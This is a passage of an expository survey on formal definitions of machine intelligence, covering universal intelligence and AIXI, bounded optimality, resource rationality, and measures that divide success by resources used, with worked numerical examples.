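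Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, extends the argument beyond reference machines. Majumdar defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by nine conditions, such as breadth, transfer between tasks and robustness. Each is relative to a set of tasks, their probabilities, a performance measure and a resource budget. Majumdar proves that the same agent can count as AGI under one distribution of tasks but not under another. However, the proof uses one distribution that puts all the probability on a task the agent does well and another that puts it all on a task the agent does badly, and few people would call performance on a single task general.

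Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small shift in the distribution can destroy an agent's generality if the agent fails at some task, but the theorem requires a shift larger than the share of failures that the definition tolerates. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the agent fails on 1%, a little over 4% of the probability has to move onto tasks it can't do before the agent stops counting as general. A tiny shift matters only to an agent already close to the limit.

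The general point holds despite these weaknesses, and it applies to universal intelligence, which weights tasks by one particular distribution. We could try to avoid choosing a distribution by requiring good results under every one, but Majumdar shows that this is equivalent to judging an agent by its result on its worst task. By that standard, Y beats X in the example by 0.2 to 0.1, whichever machine we use, and their results on other tasks don't count.

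### How far the replies go

Legg and Hutter recognized in 2007 that the ranking of two agents could depend on the machine. They proposed allowing only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They also found that natural choices hardly affected the ranking of their simple learners. The bad machines are contrived, as Leike and Hutter agree. One scrambles the actions of an agent with a fixed lifetime so that every policy is equally good, but it has no programs shorter than the number of rounds in that lifetime.

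It is hard to define "natural" without simply choosing a favourite machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to accept a machine only if it and an ordinary machine can each imitate the other using a short interpreter. But the dogmatic machine in the example can pass this test. It needs just 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine, and the interpreter in the other direction, which must include the dogma, is also short if the dogma is to do nothing. Somebody would also have to decide which machine is the ordinary one.

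Another reply is to change the agent. AIXI fails under a dogmatic prior because it explores too little, so researchers have added exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks to zero on any machine. But BayesExp has to try things that it considers very likely to be disastrous. If it falls into a trap with no way out, it counts as acting optimally from then on, because nothing better is available. Improving the agent also doesn't remove the measure's need for weights.

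Ebtekar and colleagues accept the dependence on the reference machine and try to make it harmless by giving the machine access to everything the observer already knows. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but an observer whose computer has an internet connection can fetch it with a short command, so for that observer it is simple. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than theirs only if its code already contains information about the data that the observer lacks.

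This is a good answer for prediction but not for action, because the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that avoids the evidence it needs. It also means that an agent no longer has a single score, since two testers who know different things would use different machines and might rank the same agents differently. Genewein and colleagues now concede that the choice of machine, which theorists often dismiss as irrelevant in the limit, may matter in practice.

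The replies work for some comparisons. A learner that exploits simple patterns should beat a random agent on any machine a programmer would be likely to pick. But the replies don't help to compare agents like X and Y, which are good at different things, and people most want a measure for comparisons like these.

### Getting a number out of it

Even if everyone agreed on which machine to use, nobody could calculate the score exactly. To be sure that a program is the shortest for some environment, we would have to know what all the shorter programs eventually do. Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will stop. AIXI is incomputable for the same reason.

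Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per round. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will bring. AIXI*tl* keeps only the programs that it can prove never overestimate, and follows the one with the highest estimate. This search is hopeless in practice, because even with *l* set at 100 there are more than 10³⁰ candidates to run before every action. A bad choice of universal machine can also disable the agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXI*tl* from taking any action.

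*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests changing the definition's measure of complexity to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. Legg and Hutter had mentioned the same possibility. This makes the weights computable, but it penalizes only the environment's computation, not the agent's. Legg and Hutter believe a definition of intelligence should not penalize the agent's computation.

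Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated environments by writing random programs in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random numbers. A program one bit longer is half as likely to come up, so sampling weights the environments and they did not have to calculate complexity. An agent's score, which they call its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), is its average reward over the sample. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a round, and reversed the rewards in half of the environments so that a random agent would score zero.

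The researchers tested a random agent, an agent that tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning method, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. For most agents they sampled 10,000 environments. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials the others kept their order but MC-AIXI lost its lead, because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The ranking therefore depended partly on the length of the test, although the original formula was supposed to need no such setting.

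Legg and Veness also tried different numbers of symbols on the machine's tape, swapped the order of observation and reward, and raised the limit on computation, and the results stayed much the same. That is mildly reassuring, but these were all variations on a single language, BF. They had pointed out that a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, would favour environments made of lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. They tested neither, and admitted that BF gave them only one data point.

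Another experiment varied how much MC-AIXI searches before each move, and more search consistently raised its AIQ. The formula does not account for computation, but any agent that can actually be run has a limited amount of it, and the test partly measured how much MC-AIXI was allowed to use.

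## The best program for a given machine

MC-AIXI has to stop searching and make a move, whereas AIXI's calculations are assumed to take no time. No computer could finish working out perfect play in chess, even though the rules fit on a page. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI's ideal policy leaves out such calculation. Other researchers started by asking how well an agent can behave when its thinking takes time, and some of them based their account of intelligence on the answer.

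### Satisficing and the cost of thinking

Herbert Simon, Newell's co-author on the Turing lecture, opened this line of work in the 1950s by attacking "economic man", the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory, who knows all his options, foresees their consequences and calculates which is best. Simon wanted a theory for organisms with limited information and computing power, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced that term as shorthand for the project. In one of his examples, a chess player who chose a move by checking every line of play would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon saw no reason to expect everyday problems to be easier.

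His 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* allows for a chooser that deliberately simplifies its picture of the situation until it can do the calculation. His best-known proposal is satisficing, in which the chooser sets an "aspiration level" and takes the first option that reaches it. For example, a driver might decide that any parking space within five minutes' walk of the theatre will do, and take the first one without looking for a closer one.

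People do behave like this, but satisficing makes a poor definition of intelligence because it doesn't set the aspiration level. A driver who would settle for an hour's walk satisfices just as successfully. In *Resource Rationality* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Icard quotes the economists Baumol and Quandt's quip that satisficing is "constrained maximization with only constraints and no maximization". In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian grant that researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but object that this left the rest of the agent's design fixed.

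The statistician I. J. Good distinguished "type I" rationality, the ordinary principle of maximizing expected utility, from "type II" rationality, which is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Icard illustrates the difference with Good's example of a bet on the millionth digit of π. The definition of π implies that the digit is 5, so a type I agent who knows the definition must bet on 5. (Newell's agents know the digit for the same reason.) A type II agent can decline to work it out if the prize isn't worth the effort. Another statistician, Leonard Savage, considered a similar bet in 1967 and suspected that a theory that took deliberation costs into account would lead to paradox, though he couldn't prove it.

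Eric Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) applied the idea to medicine, using the term "bounded optimality". A system is boundedly optimal if it picks the available reasoning strategy with the highest overall value, counting both the quality of the answer and the harm done by waiting for it. In Horvitz's example, a computer in an intensive-care unit must estimate the probability that a patient has a certain condition. One strategy runs random simulations, which give a very precise estimate if they run long enough. The other leaves out the less important parts of the medical model and gives a rough estimate sooner.

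Suppose the rough answer is worth 60 and takes one minute, while the precise one is worth 90 and takes five. If each minute of delay removes 5% of an answer's remaining value, the precise answer ends up worth about 70 and the rough one 57. If the patient starts gasping and each minute removes 30%, the rough answer is worth 42 and the precise one about 15. The system should therefore switch strategies as the patient gets worse, and in a bad enough emergency a stored rule that needs almost no computation may be better than either.

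But choosing a strategy also takes time. Horvitz noted in a footnote that somebody would have to limit the effort spent on choosing, by experiment or rule of thumb, to avoid an infinite regress.

### Four kinds of rationality

In 1983, the computer scientist Jon Doyle proposed defining AI as the computational study of rational behaviour, which would make a definition of rationality also a definition of intelligence. Russell and Subramanian compare four definitions of rationality.

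*Perfect rationality* means acting at every instant to maximize expected utility, given the information received so far. It is close to Newell's ideal, and AIXI is an example. A perfectly rational chess player would find the best move as soon as the opponent finished moving. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation, which takes time.

A program has *calculative rationality* if it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began thinking. A chess program that searches every line to the end has this property, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. Russell and Subramanian blame this standard for the gap between theory and practice in AI, because researchers designed programs that were right in principle and then tried to make them fast enough by trial and error. Russell and Subramanian suspect that a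 design chosen for unlimited time is often a bad starting point for a fast one, though they admit they haven't proved it.

*Metalevel rationality* is their reading of Good's type II. They divide the agent into an object level, which in chess examines positions, and a metalevel, which decides which positions to examine. For each move, a perfect metalevel would pick the search that leads to the best choice before time runs out. But comparing the vast number of possible searches is often harder than choosing the move. A third level could decide how long the metalevel should deliberate, but that decision would take time too.

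Modest versions of metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, do work. Many game programs look one move ahead, then two, then three, so they always have an answer ready and can decide whether to use the remaining time to look for a better one. Russell and Subramanian consider such methods useful approximations to metalevel rationality, but see no reason to suppose they are optimal in any sense.

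Their own choice is *bounded optimality*, which means behaving as well as possible given one's computational resources. Russell and Eric Wefald had already proposed it in a 1991 book chapter. According to Furcy's (1999) summary, the chapter would redefine all of AI as the design of boundedly optimal agents.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

In Russell and Subramanian's definition, an *agent function* gives an action for every history of percepts. It is much like Legg and Hutter's policy, except that it must produce an action at every tick of a clock, even if this is only a null action while the agent thinks. An *architecture*, *M*, is a machine that runs programs. At each tick it takes the program, its internal state and the latest percept, and returns a new internal state and an action. *M* can run only a finite set of programs, *L*_M, and each program *l* in that set produces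 one agent function when it runs on *M*.

Russell and Subramanian call an agent function *feasible* for a given machine if some program running on that machine produces it. Most agent functions are not feasible. Feasibility is stricter than computability because the program must produce the right output on time, not just eventually.

The designer supplies a utility function, which scores the whole history of the environment. The value of a program, *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), is the expected utility of the history it brings about, averaged over a set of environments **E** according to their probabilities. Perfect rationality and bounded optimality then differ only in what one maximizes over:

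*f*_opt = argmax over all agent functions *f* of *V*(*f*, **E**)

*l*_opt = argmax over programs *l* in *L*_M of *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**)

where "argmax" picks out whatever has the highest value. Suppose the environments are tournament games against human grandmasters and the machine is a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. That is 2²⁶ bits, so the machine can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Relatively few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score, and that program is bounded optimal. Russell and Subramanian add that they are not yet ready to announce which one it is.

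This removes the regress, because the agent no longer has to do the maximizing. If a chess program spends ten seconds planning its search and fifty seconds searching, the whole minute comes off its clock and affects its results. The same is true of any time it spends planning how to plan. All the levels of thinking are inside the program, so the definition accounts for the resources each one uses. And because the set of programs is finite, at least one of them must be the best.

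Searching for the best program also uses resources. Icard answers that the standard is for judging an agent from the outside, and the agent need not consult it or even try to meet it. For example, an observer can see that a driver heading for a tree should brake without deliberating, although the driver would hit the tree while working this out.

A bounded-optimal program will sometimes make bad moves. On a small machine, the best chess program may blunder in a rare position because the instructions for avoiding the blunder would take time or memory away from handling more common positions. David Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* discusses this sort of puzzle, in which it seems rational for a limited agent to act irrationally. One response is to call an action rational whenever rational deliberation produced it. Russell and Subramanian can instead say that the move is bad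 but the program is still the best available. They compare this shift from judging moves to judging programs with one in ethics, where some philosophers began to judge general rules, rather than single acts, by their consequences.

The change can also alter which behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both would do better if neither did. If players with unlimited computation play a fixed number of rounds, the only stable outcome is for both to betray in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman in which the players are machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is small enough relative to the number of rounds, an almost entirely cooperative outcome is also stable.

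### Sorting the mail

To show that one can construct a bounded-optimal program, Russell and Subramanian used the example of a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and drops the letter into a bin. The machine has several neural networks for reading postcodes, and the more accurate ones take longer. A program is a list of networks to run one after another. When the machine receives the signal for the next letter, it acts on the output of the most accurate network that has finished.

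If the designer knows exactly when the next letter will arrive, the best program is the most accurate network that can finish in time. If the arrival time is uncertain, it may be better to run a quick network first and then a slower one. Russell and Subramanian illustrate the uncertain case with three procedures, which we can think of as networks. The first has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the second 0.5 and 5 seconds, and the third 0.7 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 0 to 10 seconds.

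| Program | Quality available | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.2 from 2 seconds | 0.16 |
| Second only | 0.5 from 5 seconds | 0.25 |
| Third only | 0.7 from 7 seconds | 0.21 |
| First, then second | 0.2 from 2 seconds, 0.5 from 7 | 0.25 |
| First, then third | 0.2 from 2 seconds, 0.7 from 9 | 0.21 |

When the program runs the first network and then the second, the deadline has a 50% chance of falling between 2 and 7 seconds, when the answer has a quality of 0.2, and a 30% chance of falling later, when it has a quality of 0.5. The expected quality is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. Russell and Subramanian correctly call this sequence bounded optimal, but running the second network alone does equally well. Adding the third network at the end changes nothing because it would finish after 14 seconds.

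In Russell and Subramanian's simulation, a sequence of networks does better than a single network. The simulation has 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Accuracy rises from about 59% for the one-second network to 99% for the five-second one, then hardly increases. Letters arrive at random, and the machine can also reject a letter. The system does best at about six letters a minute, where the optimal sequence beats the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. The sequence also handles irregular arrivals better. Its performance hardly changed when the intervals between letters became more variable but still averaged 20 seconds.

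Some optimal sequence always runs the networks in order of increasing quality, so only sequences in that order need to be considered. With 40 networks, there are 2⁴⁰ of these, or about a trillion. A table of the best sequence ending with each network at each time reduces the work to at most 1.3 million comparisons, which made finding the sequence feasible.

The proof is narrower than the phrase "bounded optimal" suggests, because it covers only programs that run these networks in sequence. A different program on the same chip might reuse part of one network's work in the next and perform better than all of them. The proof also requires the designer to know every network's speed and accuracy and the distribution of arrival times. Russell and Subramanian partly relax this requirement by letting a learning algorithm supply the networks. If each learned network is within 0.01 of the best possible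 quality for its running time, and the estimate of its quality is also within 0.01, the resulting sequence is very probably within 0.03 of the optimum. The environment must stay the same in the meantime. Wang objects more generally that "limited" resources are a weaker condition than "insufficient" ones.

### One program for many deadlines

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a slightly faster processor may change which program is best. Computer scientists who study algorithms avoid a similar problem by ignoring constant factors. They care whether the time to sort *n* items grows like *n*² or like *n* log *n*, but not whether one step takes half as long on a newer machine.

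Russell and Subramanian adapted this idea. A program *l* is *asymptotically bounded optimal* on *M* if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every level of complexity *n* above *n*₀,

*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*, **E**) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*, **E**)

Here *kM* is *M* made *k* times faster, and *V*\* is a program's worst result in environments of complexity *n*. Roughly, the program's only fault is that it needs a faster machine. The factor *k* applies to the machine's speed rather than the time allowed because these programs determine when they stop.

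They then construct a single program that has this property for a whole family of time pressures. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. None of the three networks above finishes within 1 second, the first is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and the third is best for 8. The combined program therefore runs the first network twice and then the third.

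On the original machine it would finish the third network after 11 seconds, too late to be useful, so its expected quality is 0.16. On a machine four times as fast, it gives the first answer after 0.5 seconds and the third after 2.75. At every moment it is at least as good as the best sequence on the slow machine, and its expected quality is about 0.55, compared with 0.25.

A machine four times faster is enough to match the best program for any deadline. Suppose the deadline is 5 seconds. The program built for 8 seconds is at least as good as anything that finishes in 5, and running the programs for 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds takes at most 15 seconds on the old machine, or 3.75 on the new one. In general, the next deadline in the doubling series is less than twice the actual one, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than twice as long as it does, so the total is less than four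 times the actual deadline. If the component programs are only asymptotically optimal, the speed-up has to be four times the largest factor that any of them needs.

The program must also know when to stop. When the deadline is uncertain, Russell and Subramanian assume that a signal announces it. When the loss from delay is known in advance, someone must give the program an aspiration level, much like Simon's, and the program stops when its answer is good enough. They leave aside deadlines that come without warning, such as when a rival publishes while a scientist is still polishing a paper. In their simulation of the mail sorter, the combined program on the faster machine was quicker and more accurate than the optimal program on the original machine at every arrival rate they tried. This confirms the theorem, but making up for not knowing the deadline takes a machine four times as fast, which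 is a substantial requirement.

### Thermostats and faster machines

A thermostat can be perfect by this standard, as it can by Newell's, and so can a simple chess program, though neither is what most people mean by intelligence. Suppose the thermostat's machine can run only two programs, one that turns the heating on when the room is cold and one that turns it on when the room is warm. The first is better, so it is bounded optimal. Similarly, suppose a chess program faces only one opponent, who always plays the same moves. A stored list of winning replies is then bounded optimal, because no other program can do better.

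Russell and Subramanian partly anticipate this. They suggest treating AI as the study of bounded-optimal agents, especially those that run on fairly powerful computers and face complicated tasks, which excludes the thermostat. But this restriction is about which agents are worth studying and isn't part of the formal definition. Adding it would require specifying how complex and varied the environments must be and how much weight each should get. Legg and Hutter tried to derive those weights from program length, which makes them depend on the choice of reference machine, whereas Russell and Subramanian let the designer choose them. That is reasonable for a mail sorter, which has a known job, but it leaves a definition of general intelligence incomplete.

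Bounded optimality also does not rank agents on different machines. The best possible chess program for a pocket calculator may lose every game to a clumsy program on a supercomputer, yet only the first is bounded optimal. This agrees with McCarthy's low opinion of brute force and conflicts with Albus's view that computing power adds to intelligence. Comparing the two programs' values directly would favor the one on the supercomputer, but it would measure success rather than how well each program uses its machine.

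The asymptotic version makes results less dependent on a particular machine, as Russell and Subramanian intended. It accepts any fixed factor *k*, however large, so a program that needs a machine a thousand times as fast to match the best qualifies just as one that needs a machine twice as fast does. A version that uses average instead of worst results could accept the chess program that searches every line to the end, with a *k* of 10⁵⁰. Russell and Subramanian say that they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program unless *k* were enormous, a sensible limit that the definition doesn't include.

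The most serious practical objection is that nobody may be able to find the best program. Icard reports arguments that finding the best strategy under limited resources is often as hard as the task itself, and that evolution would face the same difficulty. The problem arises even for the mail sorter. Russell and Subramanian mention a result by John Binder that if a method can learn about the deadline only by querying its probability at one time after another, the number of queries grows exponentially in the worst case.

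Limits can make a search manageable, but they don't guarantee that it finds the best program. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a program that searches for a better version of itself. If the search caps the number of candidates and the time for generating and testing each one, it always ends, and any replacement it returns scores higher on the test than the current program. But the search may end without considering the best program, and the test doesn't measure what a candidate would do after the time limit.

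Russell and Subramanian reply that a standard can be useful even if people only approach it. At least one program always meets their standard, whereas no program can achieve perfect rationality. They expect learning to play a large part in finding good designs, and they hope to build complex systems from parts that are each asymptotically optimal. This is practical for some structures, because an algorithm can divide the available time among the parts in a number of steps proportional to the size of the system. They admit that their third claim, about AI as a whole, might not hold up over time.

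Russell still held to bounded optimality when he updated the argument in 2016. He thought that it was closer to the informal idea of intelligence than perfect rationality is, and that it narrowed the gap between theory and practice. The second point is more convincing, because a proof about a feasible program applies to a program that someone can run. The first is less convincing because the best program for a machine may not be intelligent, as the thermostat example shows.

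### Budgets for AI agents

These questions have become practical for AI agents that decide which tools to use and how long to keep working. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks after a cloud service. When it notices something odd, it may start extra servers and call paid diagnostic tools, and its owner may discover the cost only after the agent has gone over budget. An operating system can stop a program that exceeds a fixed limit, but it does so regardless of what the program was trying to achieve. Foster wants agents to reason about a budget instead, spending more on valuable goals and simplifying their approach as the money runs out.

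Foster takes from Simon the theory that an agent can't work out the best policy over all possible futures, so it looks for a course of action that is good enough. Others should judge its decision by the information, time and resources it had. Foster adds that the agent must continually decide how much of its resources to use on deciding, which leads to the regress Horvitz encountered. Russell and Subramanian's solution works here too. A developer can give two complete agents the same resources and the same mix of tasks, then keep the one with the better results, without showing that either divided its effort perfectly on any single task.

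*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) instead compares the effort an agent uses on a task with the least that would have been enough. An agent might, for example, use five times the necessary effort. By this standard, an agent that gathers all the context it can before a trivial task looks irrational, even if it would ordinarily seem cautious. The comparison requires knowing the minimum, which for most real tasks is as hard to find as Russell and Subramanian's best chess program.

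## Subtracting or dividing by the cost of resources

Kurzweil defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources to achieve goals, which is close to bounded optimality if the amount of resources is fixed. But many agents can choose how much to use. A chess player can think for another minute, and a delivery company can rent another hour of computing to improve its routes. Using resources optimally then means weighing their benefit against their cost, either by subtracting the cost from the benefit or by dividing the benefit by the cost.

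The two methods can give different answers. Suppose the delivery company can choose from three route-planning programs and pays $1 for each hour of computing.

| Program | Fuel saved | Computing time | Saving minus cost | Saving per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $10 | 1 hour | $9 | $10.00 |
| Medium | $100 | 20 hours | $80 | $5.00 |
| Large | $130 | 60 hours | $70 | $2.17 |

Large saves the most fuel, Medium leaves the company with the most money, and Small saves the most fuel per dollar spent. Kurzweil's wording fits both Medium and Small.

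### Resource rationality

Psychologists who study how people think with limited time and memory mostly subtract. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to the brain. The best mind for a given brain is whichever one, of all those the brain could support, has the highest expected utility over a lifetime. Since nobody can compare whole lifetimes, they divide life into episodes and look for the best heuristic, or way of reaching a decision, in each:

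*h*\* = argmax over heuristics *h* of E[*u*(result)] − E[cost of using *h*]

The cost is an opportunity cost, meaning the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and mental capacity. For example, someone who spends a minute choosing a sandwich can't use that minute to choose a flat.

Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes, commenting on Lieder and Griffiths, pointed out that bounded optimality doesn't need a separate cost term, because slow thinking already leads to worse results. Lieder and Griffiths replied that their formula follows from the lifetime version of bounded optimality. The subtracted cost represents what each decision takes away from later ones.

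*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) uses a simpler score, the total reward minus λ*N*, where *N* is the number of planning operations and λ is the amount deducted for each. For the delivery company, *N* is the number of hours and λ is $1. Subtracting λ*N* gives a reason to stop thinking. In the computer simulations in *Pause before action*, the benefit of thinking levelled off but never fell when there was no penalty for thinking. With a penalty that kept rising, the net benefit peaked and then declined.

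Dividing reward by the time spent can make an apparent mistake look sensible. If one button pays out 70% of the time and another 30%, people often press the first about 70% of the time. They win 58% of their bets this way, but could win 70% by always pressing the first. Lieder and Griffiths cite a model by Edward Vul and colleagues in which people decide by imagining what will happen. Someone who imagines one outcome and bets on it will choose the first button 70% of the time. Imagining three outcomes and going with the majority raises the winning rate to 61%, but takes longer. Suppose imagining an outcome takes one unit of time and pressing a button takes three. Imagining one outcome then wins an average of 0.58 bets in four units, and imagining three wins 0.61 in six, so imagining one wins more bets per unit of time.

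The model also predicts that people will think longer when the stakes are higher, and people do choose the better button more often in experiments with larger payments. But the model assumes that the player has to work out the answer from scratch every time. A player who remembered that the first button is better would win 70% of the time without imagining anything.

To measure how close people come to the ideal, researchers have to observe them planning. One method is a game in which the player plans a route through a network of locations with hidden gains and losses. In one version, each location adds or subtracts 5 or 10 points, and the player can click on it to see its value but must then wait three seconds. The clicks show researchers what the player is considering. Because researchers also know how long each click delays the player, they can calculate the best clicking strategy and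 compare it with what people do.

Lieder and Griffiths report that people's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent. People's clicks matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time, presumably because many other clicks are nearly as good as the best one. However, planning by clicking may differ from planning in one's head.

### When the cost is information

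Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, also trade off utility against the cost of finding a good action. In their version, an agent begins with default probabilities *p*₀(*a*) for its actions, which might represent habits or first guesses. It pays for the information needed to change them to new probabilities *p*(*a*), and chooses the new ones to maximize

E[*U*] − (1/β) × Σ *p*(*a*) ln(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*))

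The sum is zero if the agent keeps its defaults and grows as it moves away from them. The price of information is 1/β, so a high β means that information is cheap. The best probabilities turn out to be

*p*(*a*) ∝ *p*₀(*a*) × exp(β*U*(*a*))

Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0 and have equal default probabilities. When β is 1, their relative weights are *e* and 1, so the agent picks the better option with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. When β is 5, the probability is 0.99. As β grows without limit, the agent becomes an ordinary maximizer of expected utility.

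An agent can do best by sometimes choosing the worse option. When β is 1, always choosing the better option is worth 1 minus an information cost of 0.69, or 0.31. Keeping the defaults has no information cost and is worth 0.5. The compromise is worth more, 0.62, because removing the last few mistakes would raise the information cost by more than it raised the expected payoff. *Decision, Inference, and Information* calls the result a "soft" policy, one that chooses actions partly at random.

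The agent's default probabilities also affect its choice. If its habit is to choose the better option with a probability of only 0.1, it chooses that option with probability 0.23 when β is 1 and 0.94 when β is 5. This models someone who keeps driving the old way to work until the time saved is worth the trouble of changing.

The formula is exact and doesn't require knowing how the agent thinks, but for the same reason its cost can be far from the amount of computation the agent does. If two options start out equally likely, the cost of choosing one is at most 0.69 nats, or one bit, whether the agent has to pick the larger of two numbers or the winning one of two chess moves. β has to account for the difference in difficulty. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) makes a similar point that the cost of reducing uncertainty depends on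 the process and on which resource we count.

### Dividing by resources

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel originally defined intelligence, as Legg and Hutter quote him, as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", with no mention of cost. In 2010 he proposed a measure called efficient pragmatic general intelligence, which divides by the resources used. When an agent's use of resources is predictable, we can write it in simplified form as

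Σ ν(μ) × γ(*g*, μ) × *V*/*Q*

where ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(*g*, μ) is the weight of goal *g* in that environment, *V* is how well the agent achieves the goal, and *Q* is the computation it uses. It resembles universal intelligence, but the weights can reflect the environments and goals that the agent is likely to meet, so they need not come from program lengths.

Because the measure divides each task's result by the resources used before adding the results, one success that uses few resources can outweigh a great deal of failure. For example, with two tasks weighted 0.5 each, an agent that achieves 0.9 on both, using 30 units of computation on each, scores 0.03. An agent that achieves 0.6 on the first task with 2 units and fails the second completely scores 0.15, five times as much.

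Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". According to a page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, optimization means steering the future into a small set of desired outcomes, out of all the possible ones, using as few resources as possible. "Cross-domain" means that the optimization has to work in many areas, so Kasparov counts as more intelligent than Deep Blue even though he lost to it at chess.

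Yudkowsky measured an agent's success in bits. We rank the possible outcomes from best to worst and find what fraction are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Each halving of that fraction adds a bit, so an outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. We then compare the bits with the resources used. This requires only a ranking of outcomes, whereas Goertzel's formula needs a number for how well the agent achieved each goal. But we still have to decide what counts as a separate outcome. If we divide failures into more separate outcomes than successes, the same success falls within a smaller fraction of the outcomes and gets more bits.

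### Why a ratio favours small systems

Imagine choosing one of 1,024 boxes, each with a different prize. Opening every box and taking the best prize scores 10 bits in 1,024 steps, or about 0.01 bits per step. Asking an attendant ten yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the number of boxes that could hold the best prize, scores the same 10 bits in ten steps, or 1 bit per step. A measure of intelligence should reflect this kind of difference.

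The third way is to pick a box at random. This takes one step and yields about 1.4 bits on average, because the pick is sometimes lucky. Measured in bits per step, it is more efficient than asking good questions.

Goertzel's ratio has a similar weakness. Some environments give full reward whatever the agent does. An agent that does nothing collects that reward using almost no resources, so its score grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. We could repair this by counting only the reward above what a passive or random agent would get, but that doesn't help with small but real achievements, such as the $10 that the program Small saved.

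Another fix is to compare only agents that achieve the same goal. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) calls one agent more intelligent than another if it achieves the same goal with the same information but fewer resources, such as energy. If you have kicked a ball over a fence, the direct route to it is the intelligent one because it uses the least energy. If the ball has landed in an angry neighbour's garden, it may be more intelligent to watch first or take a roundabout route under cover, since a confrontation could use more energy later.

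Lawrence's rule handles small systems well, because picking a box blindly rarely achieves what ten good questions do. But it leaves many pairs unranked. Small, Medium and Large save different amounts of fuel, so the rule can't compare them unless we set a target. If the target is $100, Small fails and Medium beats Large, but if it is $120, only Large succeeds.

### Useful information per unit of energy

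Energy is an attractive resource to measure because computers, brains and bacteria all use it. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) divides by energy but focuses mainly on the numerator. Crystals and hurricanes create order without being intelligent, so a measure should count only structure useful to the system. Djordjevic defines intelligence as the capacity to acquire, compress and use such structure, with limited resources, to improve prediction, control and robustness across a range of environments.

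Useful structure here means information in the system's internal state about what will matter to its survival or goals, beyond what its recent observations provide. The efficiency of learning is the gain in useful structure divided by the work dissipated, which is the energy lost as heat while the system learns.

In Djordjevic's example, three agents train for eight rounds. Each round presents two random bits, one that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant. The first agent learns the rule and stores only the relevant bit. The second memorizes the right action for every combination of bits, and the third stores only the irrelevant bit. Djordjevic measures energy in units of Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

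| Agent | Useful bits gained | Energy used | Useful bits per unit of energy | Success across varied environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 1.00 |
| Memorizer | 1 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.54 |
| Noise memorizer | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The rule learner and the memorizer both act perfectly in training, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them there. The memorizer does much worse in environments with more irrelevant bits. But its lower efficiency comes directly from the assumption that it erases three bits a round while the others erase two. Real computers also use far more energy than the theoretical minimum, so measured ratios could be quite different.

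Djordjevic recognizes that a fully trained system gains no new information, so its efficiency is zero however capable it is. Djordjevic therefore treats the ratio as a measure of learning only, and reports a system's success across environments and its stock of useful information separately. The ratio also goes to infinity as the energy approaches zero. Djordjevic answers that Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for any physical learner, but the ratio still favours small systems. A device that gained one useful bit by erasing two would score 0.5, eight times the rule learner's score. Reporting success separately is the better protection, although it means giving up a single number for intelligence.

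### Who sets the price?

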